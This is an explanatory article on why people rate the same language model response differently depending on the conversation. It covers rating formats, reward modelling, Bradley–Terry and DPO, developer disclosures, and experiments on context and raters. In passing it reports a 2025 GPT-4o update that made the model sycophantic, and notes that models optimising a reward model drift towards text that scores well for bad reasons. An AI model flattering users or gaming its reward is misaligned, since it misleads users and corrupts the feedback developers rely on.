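# Why people rate the same language model response differently in different conversations

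## How ratings of model responses are collected and used in training

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to rate the models' responses and also collect ratings from ordinary users. They use the ratings to compare models and to train the next version. A rating depends partly on the conversation, though in both cases companies treat it as information about the response. People can rate the same response high after one conversation and low after another, and the person who held the conversation may rate the response differently from someone who reads the conversation later.

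Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen she can take for a headache, and the model replies, "Adults can take 200 to 400 mg every four to six hours, with food. Don't exceed 1,200 mg in a day unless a doctor tells you to." If her question opened the conversation, the answer is short, correct and probably all she wanted. But if she mentioned three messages earlier that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the same answer is bad advice, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A rater who sees only the question and the answer cannot tell these cases apart.

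### Scores and choices

The conversation history, *h*, is everything said before the response, including the user's latest message. The response, *y*, is the single model message that someone rates. In the example, *y* is the two lines about ibuprofen, and *h* either includes the remark about warfarin or doesn't. Technical texts usually use *x*, for "prompt", which in a conversation of several turns means the same thing as *h*.

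A score grades one response by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives an example of a five-step scale from "very poor" to "excellent". *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". It recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 and hid the number from raters so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply are a score with two steps.

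A choice compares two responses to the same *h*. Many interfaces also let raters mark how strong their preference is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. In its early work, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. But Lambert notes that Anthropic's researchers and others reduced these graded answers to a record of which response won before training on them.

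Developers mostly train on choices between responses, though scores have some advantages. Kirk and colleagues point out that a researcher can turn scores into a ranking but not a ranking into scores, and that scores show how strong a preference is. They also concede that scoring takes more thought, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may be another person's 50. Choices avoid the second problem because each rater judges both responses by the same personal standard. But a choice shows only which response the rater preferred, and Lambert stresses that both may be wrong. A rater who sees two dosage answers that both fail to account for the warfarin will still pick one of them, perhaps the better written.

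### Three ways of collecting a rating

Both scores and choices can come from raters who differ in how much of the conversation they see and whether they took part in it. An *isolated rating* comes from someone who sees the response and at most the latest user message. A *transcript rating* comes from someone who reads the conversation history but took no part in it. An *interactive rating* comes from the *participant*, the person who held the conversation, either during it or just after. Anyone who rates someone else's conversation is an *observer*.

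| Way of rating | What the rater sees | Who wrote the user's messages | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | *y* and at most the latest user message | Someone else | Not the rater |
| Transcript | *h* and *y*, as text | Someone else | Not the rater |
| Interactive | *h* and *y*, as the conversation unfolds | The rater | The rater, through the next message and sometimes by picking the response that the conversation continues from |

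A rater who sees the ibuprofen answer in isolation would probably approve of it in both conversations. A careful reader of the transcript would notice the warfarin. The user's own rating is harder to predict. She knows what drugs she takes, but she probably doesn't know that these two interact, or she wouldn't have asked, so she may well give a thumbs-up to advice that could hurt her. She may also know something that isn't in the transcript, such as that her doctor stopped the warfarin last week. Interactive raters therefore have some knowledge that transcript raters lack, but a transcript rater may know about a drug interaction that the user doesn't.

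In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) drew a related distinction between the first-person perspective of the user and the third-party perspective of everyone else, and objected that standard evaluation relied only on the third party. Their third party includes both isolated and transcript raters, who need to be kept separate here. They also distinguished judging the final output from judging the whole process that led to it, and judging quality from judging personal liking (a reader can think a story good and still not enjoy it). These two distinctions are easy to confuse with perspective, so if participants and observers disagree, researchers need to check that both groups answered the same question about the same thing before attributing the disagreement to who took part.

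A researcher can show a stored response to any number of observers, or show it after two different conversation histories and compare the ratings. Researchers cannot repeat a live conversation this way, because it has only one participant, whose next message depends on the response they just received.

Developers have a practical reason to use interactive rating. Lambert raises a question he credits to John Schulman, whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the responses. The concern is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Separating the two roles is easy when each conversation has only one turn. Lambert argues that it is hardly practical in longer conversations, because someone must choose a response in real time for the conversation to continue. Developers often collect a preference only at the last turn. When they collect one at every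 turn, the conversation usually continues from the response the rater chose.

### From choices to a trained model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard way to use such choices to change a model's behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages. First, the developer takes a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tunes it on good example responses so that it answers questions. Second, the developer samples several responses to each of many prompts, has people compare them, and trains a *reward model* to predict which response people prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model until its responses score highly on the reward model.

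The material for the reward model is a set of *preference pairs*. Each consists of a history *h*, the response that the rater chose and the response that the rater rejected. The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(*h*, *y*), for a history and a response. The rater never supplied that number, only a choice, so training needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

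P(A preferred to B given *h*) = σ(r(*h*, A) − r(*h*, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores for A and B give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For each pair the training procedure computes a loss,

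loss = −log σ(r(*h*, chosen) − r(*h*, rejected))

and changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs. Say the model currently puts the chosen response one point ahead. The loss is then 0.31 and the correction is small. If the model has the chosen response one point behind, the loss is 1.31 and the push on the difference between the two scores is nearly three times as strong. Suppose that many people compare the same A and B after the same *h*, and 73 in 100 choose A. The loss is lowest when A leads by log(73/27), or about one point.

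A lead in reward therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much they care. Response A gets a large lead if nearly everyone finds it very slightly better, but no lead if half the raters love A and the other half love B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise identifies the drawback of pairwise comparison as not showing how strongly people prefer a response. The formula also uses only differences in reward, so adding five points to the score of every response to a given *h* leaves every predicted choice the same. The pairs show which answer to the ibuprofen question people prefer within one conversation, but not whether that answer was better received in this conversation than in another.

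Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning begins. The language model writes responses to many histories, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model is only an approximation to what people would have said, and a language model that pursues it without restraint drifts towards text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises the average of

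r(*h*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *h*) / π₀(*y* | *h*))

where π(*y* | *h*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀ is the same probability under a fixed reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers rarely go through the stages once. They keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Lambert explains one reason: preference data works best when the responses in it come from the current family of models, since different models write differently.

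*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same preference pairs to train the language model without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. It replaces r(*h*, *y*) in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π(*y* | *h*) / π₀(*y* | *h*)) and minimises the same loss.

A developer who has scores for several responses to one prompt can convert them into a preference pair by matching the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, as was done for UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. A lone thumbs-up is harder to use this way because there is no second response to the same *h* to compare it with. Lambert mentions Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a training method for single responses labelled only as positive or negative. A developer can also use a *conversation-level reward*, which rewards the whole conversation instead of each response in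 it.

### What developers are known to use

Preference ratings are now one of several sources of feedback used in training. According to Lambert, rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, improve performance where such checks exist, while preference training shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Other language models also supply many of the preference judgements that people once gave. Lambert writes that the proportions of human and AI preference data used for the latest models are unknown, though leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

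The companies' own documents show that they still use human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through data platforms. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes preference data from reinforcement learning in its description of the training text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and the summary that Google (2026) published under European Union rules both list "human-preference data" as part of the later training of Gemini models.

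OpenAI has been more specific about ratings from users, largely because of a failure. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because several changes were made at once, it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed to the increase in sycophancy, but the disclosure establishes that ratings the public gives while using the model have fed directly into training. OpenAI also described small trials before release, in which it compares models using users' thumbs ratings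 and their preferences between two responses shown side by side.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user gives a response a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic likewise stores the entire related conversation, for up to five years under its commercial terms, and may use it in training. The developer can therefore keep *h* together with *y* and the rating, or at least the part of *h* that was typed or pasted into the chat. Anthropic, for example, excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copied it into the conversation.

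The documents give much less detail about the paid raters. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content, with enforcement since August 2026, but the summaries cover the sources of data more than how people judged it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with the company's products and data created by vendors and professionals, but has no entry for preference ratings. This is weak evidence that OpenAI collected none, since AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 such summaries, found that vague and incomplete information was a general problem. Anthropic's "preference selection" could mean that workers chat with the model and choose as they go, read finished transcripts, or see a single question with two answers. The company's system card does not specify which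 of these it uses, or how much of the conversation the workers see.

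## What it means for a rating to depend on the conversation

The amount of a conversation that raters see matters only if the conversation changes their ratings. To test this, a researcher can show one rater the same response after two different histories, *h* and *h′*, and change nothing else. Her rating depends on the conversation if the average score she would give over many repetitions differs between *h* and *h′*. When she instead chooses between two responses, A and B, her choice depends on the conversation if she would pick A more often after one history than after the other.

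Because *h* includes the latest user message, the claim is trivially true when that message changes. For example, an answer about ibuprofen is a bad response to a question about tyre pressure. In the more interesting cases, the response and the latest message stay the same and only the earlier messages differ.

### Other reasons why ratings differ

The definition refers to averages because people do not repeat their judgements reliably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called one slightly better.

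This sample is small, but it gives an idea of the size of random error. Suppose a rater leans towards one of two answers and picks it with probability *p* each time. Two independent judgements then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. Such a rater chooses a different answer in about a third of repeated comparisons even when the conversation history stays the same, so a single switch after the history changes is weak evidence that the change caused it.

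Differences between raters can also look like an effect of the conversation. If one person reads the response after a pleasant exchange and another reads it after an unpleasant one, the second may simply be stricter, or may understand the task differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Raters also use the scale differently. Subtracting each rater's average score corrects for this, but only if each rater saw both kinds of conversation. If some raters saw only unpleasant ones, the subtraction also removes the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

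Having the same person rate the response after both histories avoids these problems, but she may remember her first rating. Researchers can instead randomly assign many people to one of the two histories and compare the average ratings. The test is easier with language models as judges, since a new run has no memory of the last one. *AMEL* (2026) reports such a test on 12 models. The next verdict shifted towards whichever kind of verdict, positive or negative, dominated the history, and the shift was significant in ten of the models. The average shift was small, at 0.17 standard deviations, and five turns of history had the same effect as fifty. The design isolates the effect of the history, but the results are not evidence about people.

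A response's rating can also change with the other responses on the screen while *h* stays the same. For example, *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the *decoy effect* with two comparable products. Adding a third product that is clearly worse than one of them, but not worse than the other, makes people more likely to choose the product that is clearly better than the third.

Near-copies cause a different problem. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a group in which half the people like dogs and half like cats. "Dog" and "cat" tie when they are the only options. When "feline" is added, the cat lovers split their votes between two words for the same animal, so "dog" should get half the votes and the others a quarter each. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options cannot produce both results, because in that model the ratio of "dog" choices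 to "cat" choices stays the same whatever else is on offer. Economists call this assumption *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

This assumption can mislead a reward model. Suppose 70% of raters prefer informative answers, and each rater picks from three informative answers and one concise one. Raters then pick each informative answer about 23% of the time and the concise one 30% of the time, so the fitted model scores concise answers higher. Xu and colleagues produced this kind of failure with lists of one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses. They add that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual training on pairs. Researchers measuring the effect of conversation history should still show the same set of responses each time.

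### Why the history changes the rating

Conversation history can have a real effect on a rating for at least four reasons, which differ in whether the response has become more or less valuable to the user.

The conversation history can reveal what the user needs, as the remark about warfarin did. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reproduces a similar case from Anthropic's dialogue data. A user asks how much shrimp someone with a shellfish allergy can have and then writes, "So it's fine to have like three shrimp". A rater who sees only that last message has no reason to think of an allergy. Needs can also build up over several turns. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a user asks for a light travel laptop, adds a budget of $900 and Linux support, and begins her next message with "Not that one".

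Such cases are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, and three models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. One example is "Is coffee good for you?", where the right answer depends on whether the user has high blood pressure. Giving raters such context sometimes changed which of two models won. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compares a model's answers to full conversations with its answers to the last message alone. A model judge found a material difference in an estimated 44.7% of cases (95% interval: 34% to 56%). The full-conversation answer scored higher in 36% of cases and lower in 6%. Because the responses changed, the experiment does not measure how ratings of a fixed response change, but it suggests how often a good answer depends on earlier turns.

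When a rating changes for this reason, the value of the response has changed too. But information about a user does not always call for a different answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the answer that drew on their personal details in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer written without those details in 41.9%. When the model had instructions to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

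The history can also make a response redundant or inconsistent. In another dialogue that Dsouza and Kovatchev reproduce, a user asks how to steal a car. The assistant refuses, suggests a rental company or a lift from a friend, and refuses again when the user insists. When the user replies that he doesn't care, one candidate response repeats that stealing cars is illegal and dangerous and suggests Uber or Lyft. Most of this would be acceptable as a first reply, but as a third reply it adds almost nothing, so a lower rating reflects that the response really is less useful there.

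A rater may mark a response down for contradicting an earlier one, even when the new response is correct. Suppose the model said earlier that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and now says that it isn't. The new answer should be rated higher in this conversation than it would be on its own, because it is especially valuable to a user who has just received the wrong advice.

People also judge a response against the earlier ones in the conversation. They rate a good answer lower after three excellent answers than after three useless ones, even though its value to the user is the same in both cases.

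Finally, the conversation can change the rater's beliefs or mood. Someone whose request the model has misunderstood four times may rate the fifth response low even if it is right, though her annoyance does not make the response less useful. Loss of trust, however, can make a response less useful. A user who has caught the model inventing a citation will doubt its next claim and have to check it, so she gets less from the claim even if it is accurate. But if the model has convinced her of something false and she rejects a correct answer because of it, her low rating reflects only that mistake.

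One message can have several of these effects. For example, a user who complains that the answers are too long is annoyed, and she has also said that she needs shorter ones.

### Level shifts and reversals

A change of history can affect all the candidate responses equally or help some more than others. To separate the two, write the rater's score as

r(*h*, *y*) = q(*h*, *y*) + g(*h*)

where g(*h*) is the part that all candidate responses to *h* share, and q(*h*, *y*) is the part specific to one response in that conversation. The split needs a convention, because one could add five points to every q and take five from g without changing any score. A convenient one is to let g(*h*) be the average score of the candidates, so that q measures how far each response is above or below that average.

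Both responses in a paired choice follow the same history. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives

P(A preferred to B given *h*) = σ([q(*h*, A) + g(*h*)] − [q(*h*, B) + g(*h*)]) = σ(q(*h*, A) − q(*h*, B))

and g(*h*) cancels. In a score it remains, because there is nothing to subtract it from.

A *level shift* is a change of history that alters g(*h*) but not the differences in q, so all scores move by the same amount and every choice probability stays the same. A *reversal* is a change of history that alters the differences in q enough to switch which of two responses the rater prefers.

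The example below compares a short answer A and a long answer B to the same question after three different conversation histories. The scores are invented, and ten points on the rating scale equal one logit, the unit for score differences in the Bradley–Terry formula.

| What came before | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead in logits | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth conversation | 80 | 65 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
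| A frustrating conversation | 60 | 45 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| The user has said she is a beginner | 55 | 75 | −2 | 0.12 |

Frustration lowers each answer's score by 20 points and doesn't change the choice between them, so it is a pure level shift. The beginner's remark reverses the preference because she needs the longer explanation. It also lowers the average of the two scores from 72.5 to 65, so a reversal can come with a change in level. Other changes to the conversation history fall between the two definitions. If the scores had gone from 80 and 65 to 60 and 55, A would still be preferred, but the probability of choosing it would have dropped to 0.62.

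Comparing scores from different conversations is misleading. For example, a rater might give response A 60 after a frustrating conversation and response B 65 after a smooth one, even though they prefer A by the same margin in both. A model that happens to receive more of the frustrating conversations will have a lower average score for that reason alone.

Choices between two answers avoid this error, but they do not show that the frustrated user was less satisfied with both. More paired data would not help. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that a given set of choice probabilities determines the scores only up to an added constant, and each conversation history has its own unknown constant.

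Both g(*h*) and q(*h*, *y*) can reflect the rater's mood as well as the real value of the response. Standards of comparison and mood probably produce level shifts more often than the user's needs do. But if a user asks how to recover a file that no longer exists anywhere, no honest answer can help her much, and this lowers g(*h*). Mood can also change q(*h*, *y*), for instance when an irritated user loses patience with long answers in particular.

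The cancellation also requires the history to add the same amount to both responses. Frustration might instead make a rater careless. If that halved A's lead from 1.5 logits to 0.75, the probability of choosing A would fall from 0.82 to 0.68, so the history would affect the choices. Scores can also be distorted at the ends of the scale. If an excellent conversation would push A to 110 and B to 95, a slider that stops at 100 would record A's lead as 5 points instead of 15.

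Random error makes reversals hard to detect from single choices. In the example, one choice after the smooth conversation and one after the frustrating conversation will differ about 30% of the time, even though the rater's preference is the same. One choice after the smooth conversation and one after the beginner's remark, where the preference reverses, will differ about 74% of the time. A researcher needs many choices under each history to tell a reversal from random error.

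Reversals are easy to construct. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 examples in which, for every context, another context reverses the preference between the same two responses. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, with one context calling for nutritional facts and history and the other for the effect on the food industry. They designed the examples to reverse, so the dataset cannot show how often reversals happen in ordinary conversations.

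### Scoring and comparing the same responses

If g(*h*) were the only difference between scores and choices, the two would agree whenever both responses followed the same history, because subtracting B's score from A's removes g(*h*) just as a direct comparison does. Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment can be used to check this. They took 720 items from Anthropic's dialogue data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with a conversation history and two responses. The raters were 33 people on a graduate computer science course, who judged the same items in two formats. They scored each response by itself from 1 to 5, and at a different time, with the items reshuffled, they chose between the two responses or said that neither was better.

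A rater's scores for two responses implied the same preference as that rater's direct choice between them in 60% of cases. Counting a tie in either format as compatible with any answer raises agreement to 88%. In the other 12% of cases, the rater scored one response higher but chose the other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.50. Two different people using the same format agreed in 54% of cases for scores and 59% for choices. Without correcting for chance, one person's answers in the two formats therefore agreed only slightly more often than two people's answers in the same format.

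Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found a similar pattern in *Peering Through Preferences*. In nearly 60% of 500 human comparisons, the choice between two responses did not match the scores they received when rated singly. Most of these mismatches involved a tie in one format but not the other, and the two formats favoured opposite responses in only about 14% of comparisons. In one case, people who compared the two responses liked one for its density, while people who scored them singly marked it down for that.

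Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. Neither format produced clearly more agreement between raters, which counts against the common belief that choices are more reliable. The formats also produced disagreement about different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when its two raters were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they did not have anyone repeat the same task, so random error could explain much of the mismatch. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants reversed their preference in about a third of comparisons even though the format stayed the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment did not measure g(*h*), because it did not show the same response after different histories.

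### Whether such a rating is still a preference

One objection is that a rating which changes with the conversation is not a preference over responses. On this view, someone who really prefers response A to response B should do so whatever was said beforehand, and a rating that the conversation can reverse reflects the situation more than the response.

Pitis and colleagues use a distinction that answers this version of the objection. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Many judgements of responses are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. A rater whose preferences are consistent given a history can prefer the short answer after a smooth conversation and the long one for a beginner without contradiction. The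 reward model r(*h*, *y*) already allows for this. Level shifts are even less of a problem because they don't change which response the rater prefers.

No two conversations are exactly alike, though, so if every detail of *h* may count, even completely erratic ratings would qualify as preferences given a history. This reply therefore needs two conditions. The rater should give the same response the same rating after the same history, apart from random error, and a change of wording that keeps the meaning should not change the rating.

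Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that ratings generally meet these conditions. They argue that people often give a rating without having a preference, or construct one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no real preference and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, these proportions do not show how common such ratings are across PRISM. They also matched the cases only by prompt, response and model, so anything else on the screen could have affected the scores.

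Wording also affects ratings. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of ratings for pairs of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. These are ratings of prompts, not responses, but they fail the second condition in a way that would worry a developer.

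*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) offers different evidence that raters construct their preferences. Fifty people chose between pairs of model responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, Wu secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of these swaps. People often fail to recognise what they chose and will defend the alternative, but the experiment does not show that they would choose differently if they saw both responses again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people with a strong initial preference usually chose the same side three days later.

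The remaining disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on. They object to treating ratings the same way when the rater has no preference, or when the ratings follow surface features such as wording and order. Even a preference that is stable for a given conversation history may be a poor training target, since a rater who reliably marks down correct answers when annoyed consistently misjudges their value. It is largely unknown how many ratings fail the conditions because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the most widely used preference datasets rarely contain repeated ratings of the same response by the same person.

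## What changes when an outside rater sees more of the conversation

The simplest way to test whether outside raters use the conversation history is to compare ratings of the same responses made with and without it. This test is cruder than swapping one history for another, because a rater who doesn't see the history still has to imagine a user, guess what that user wants, and rate the response accordingly.

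### Film recommendations with and without the history

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, ran this test on 40 conversations from ReDial, a collection of chats in which one person asks for a film to watch and another recommends one. People therefore wrote both the requests and the "system" responses. Each conversation had ten or eleven messages of about 14 words each. The researchers chose one response from each conversation, and crowdworkers judged it after seeing none, some or all of the earlier messages. Three workers judged each response in each condition.

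The workers answered one of two questions. For relevance, they decided whether a recommended film fitted the user's request, yes or no. For usefulness, they also saw the user's next message and rated the response as very, somewhat or not useful to the user. A film can match the requested genre and still be useless to someone who dislikes its lead actor, and often a rater can learn this only from the user's reply.

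Workers who saw no history rated more responses as relevant, and more as useful, than workers who did. Siro and colleagues explain that these workers had less evidence against the response. ReDial users usually state their preferences early, so the latest message may only ask for something similar to an earlier request. A worker who hasn't seen that request can't tell when the recommended film is wrong for it, and gives the film the benefit of the doubt.

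The increase in ratings is probably not the same for every response. Raters need the conversation history to notice that a response repeats or contradicts something said earlier, or disregards an allergy, but they can recognize a rude or garbled response without it. Rating responses in isolation should therefore inflate scores more for a model that ignores what users have told it than for one that uses that information. The ReDial experiment cannot confirm this because the workers judged only one response per conversation.

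Siro and colleagues also measured how much the workers agreed with each other. The last three rows of the table come from a second phase, in which workers saw a short substitute for the conversation history.

| What raters saw of the earlier conversation | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first stated request or preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
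| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A statement by GPT-4 of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the history, probably because those who can read the request don't have to guess what it was. The increase is uncertain, though. With two raters, 40 responses and evenly divided labels, a kappa of about 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.13. Averaging over several pairs of workers reduces this somewhat, but Siro and colleagues tested whether each kappa differed from chance, not whether the kappas differed from each other.

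The labels are better evidence that the history mattered. Relevance labels given without history matched those given with the full history in 61% of conversations. If workers used "relevant" and "not relevant" about equally often, kappas of 0.53 and 0.70 mean that two workers in the same condition agreed about 77% and 85% of the time, so changing the amount of history produced more mismatches than changing the worker did.

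For usefulness, the labels without history and with full history matched in only 15% of conversations (six of 40). Random choices among three labels would have matched about a third of the time. A figure this far below chance suggests that the full history moved many labels in the same direction, for instance from "very useful" to "somewhat useful", but the sample is too small for the exact figure to mean much.

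### The user's next message

Agreement on usefulness was already high without any history, probably because workers could see the user's next message. If she writes that she will watch the film tonight, they hardly need to know what she said before. The full history can contain evidence that conflicts with that message. Siro and colleagues describe cases in which the recommender repeated a film that the user had already seen or mentioned, and the user then said she intended to watch it. Workers may disagree in such cases because some go by her stated intention and others by the repetition.

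Workers who see only a polite reply may all agree that the recommendation was useful and all be wrong, so lower agreement in such cases is not a sign of worse ratings. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the users, so they could not check which condition came closest to the users' judgement. For that reason, they decline to recommend an optimal amount of history.

The relevance and usefulness tasks differed in their question and scale as well as in whether raters saw the user's next message, but an older experiment tested the effect of the message alone. In *Beyond Turing* (2019), Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues took 30 responses from each of four collections of dialogues. Four raters, who also wrote the paper, scored how satisfied the user would be from 1 to 5, first from the history and response alone and then with the user's next message as well. Agreement rose in all four collections.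 Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, rose from 0.36 to 0.62 for calls to a bus information line and from 0.17 to 0.35 for Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations.

Without the next message, the raters again scored the response higher more often (35.0% of cases) than lower (18.6%), and they gave the same score in 46.3%. But they knew what the experiment was meant to show, and a user's next message can be interpreted in more than one way. In one example, a user asks how hard a climb is, and the response explains that there are few places to put one's hands and feet. The raters gave it a 5, then lowered the score to 3 when they saw that the user next asked, "What did you do last week?" They took the change of subject as a loss of interest, but people also change the subject when they have a full answer.

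In another example, the bus system asked a caller where he wanted to leave from, recognized his answer as "eight", and responded with a sample question about buses to the airport. This response scored 2 when raters couldn't see what the caller said next, and 5 when they could see that he gave a street name. His cooperation got the conversation back on track, so the raters were partly rewarding his patience.

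Siro and colleagues again studied the effect of user feedback in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2024), with crowdworkers and language models as raters, and concluded that this feedback is important for evaluating systems. A reward model that scores a response when the language model writes it cannot take the user's next message into account.

### Shorter substitutes for the history

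Long transcripts take time to read, and tired raters make mistakes. In their second phase, Siro and colleagues therefore tested three substitutes for the full transcript. The first was the user's earliest message stating a request or preference, which a simple rule found by searching the first few messages for phrases such as "looking for". GPT-4 wrote the other two, a summary less than half as long as the conversation and a statement of what the user wanted.

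Workers agreed most on both questions when they saw the user's own early message, though on relevance they agreed only slightly more than with the full history. They agreed no more when shown GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted than when shown nothing. Workers complained that the summaries did not convey the user's emotion, and Siro and colleagues add that GPT-4 sometimes misrepresented the order of the dialogue.

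How well the early message works depends on the kind of conversation. ReDial users tend to keep one preference throughout, so a single message contains most of what a rater needs. The message also gives all workers the same fact to check, which makes them more likely to agree even if that fact is not enough to judge the response. Siro and colleagues acknowledge that the label the workers agreed on may not always have been the most accurate. In the ibuprofen example, raters who saw only the first request for headache relief could all approve a dangerous answer.

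The choice of substitute also affected the ratings. Workers marked 60% of responses "not useful" when they saw the user's early message but 45% when they saw the summary. If a developer switches between the two, quality could therefore appear to change even though the responses are the same.

### Context invented for a single question

Malaviya and colleagues instead identified 1,881 underspecified queries that had no earlier conversation, then used language models to write one for each in the form of follow-up questions and answers. For the question about coffee, an invented exchange might establish that the user has high blood pressure. Queries had about nine such pairs on average, and GPT-4o selected answers that were consistent with each other.

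One study compared the responses of three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the raters saw the invented context. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, both saw it, and the models wrote new responses. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of context on raters, because the responses are the same in both. The third condition also measures how well each model uses the context.

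Three people rated each combination of 100 queries, three pairs of models and three conditions, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Each rater preferred one of two responses or declared a tie. Five language models also judged the response pairs for the full set of queries. The table shows the share of queries that each model won by majority vote in the clean test, with ties making up the rest.

| Models compared | Raters | Wins without context | Wins with context for raters only |
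|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% |
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Language models | 39% / 53% | 54% / 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | Language models | 47% / 47% | 45% / 55% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | Language models | 55% / 39% | 47% / 53% |

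When the language-model judges saw the context, they changed their preferred model in all three pairs, though they had rated Claude and Llama almost equally without it. Human raters preferred the same model in each pair with or without the context. The largest change in their ratings was in Claude's win rate, which fell from 59% to 46%, mostly because ties rose from 4% to 18%. Even that fall could be due to chance, since the human win rates are based on 80 to 93 queries with a clear majority. Human raters changed their preferred model only in the third condition, where the responses were written for the context and GPT-4o and Gemma overtook their rivals.

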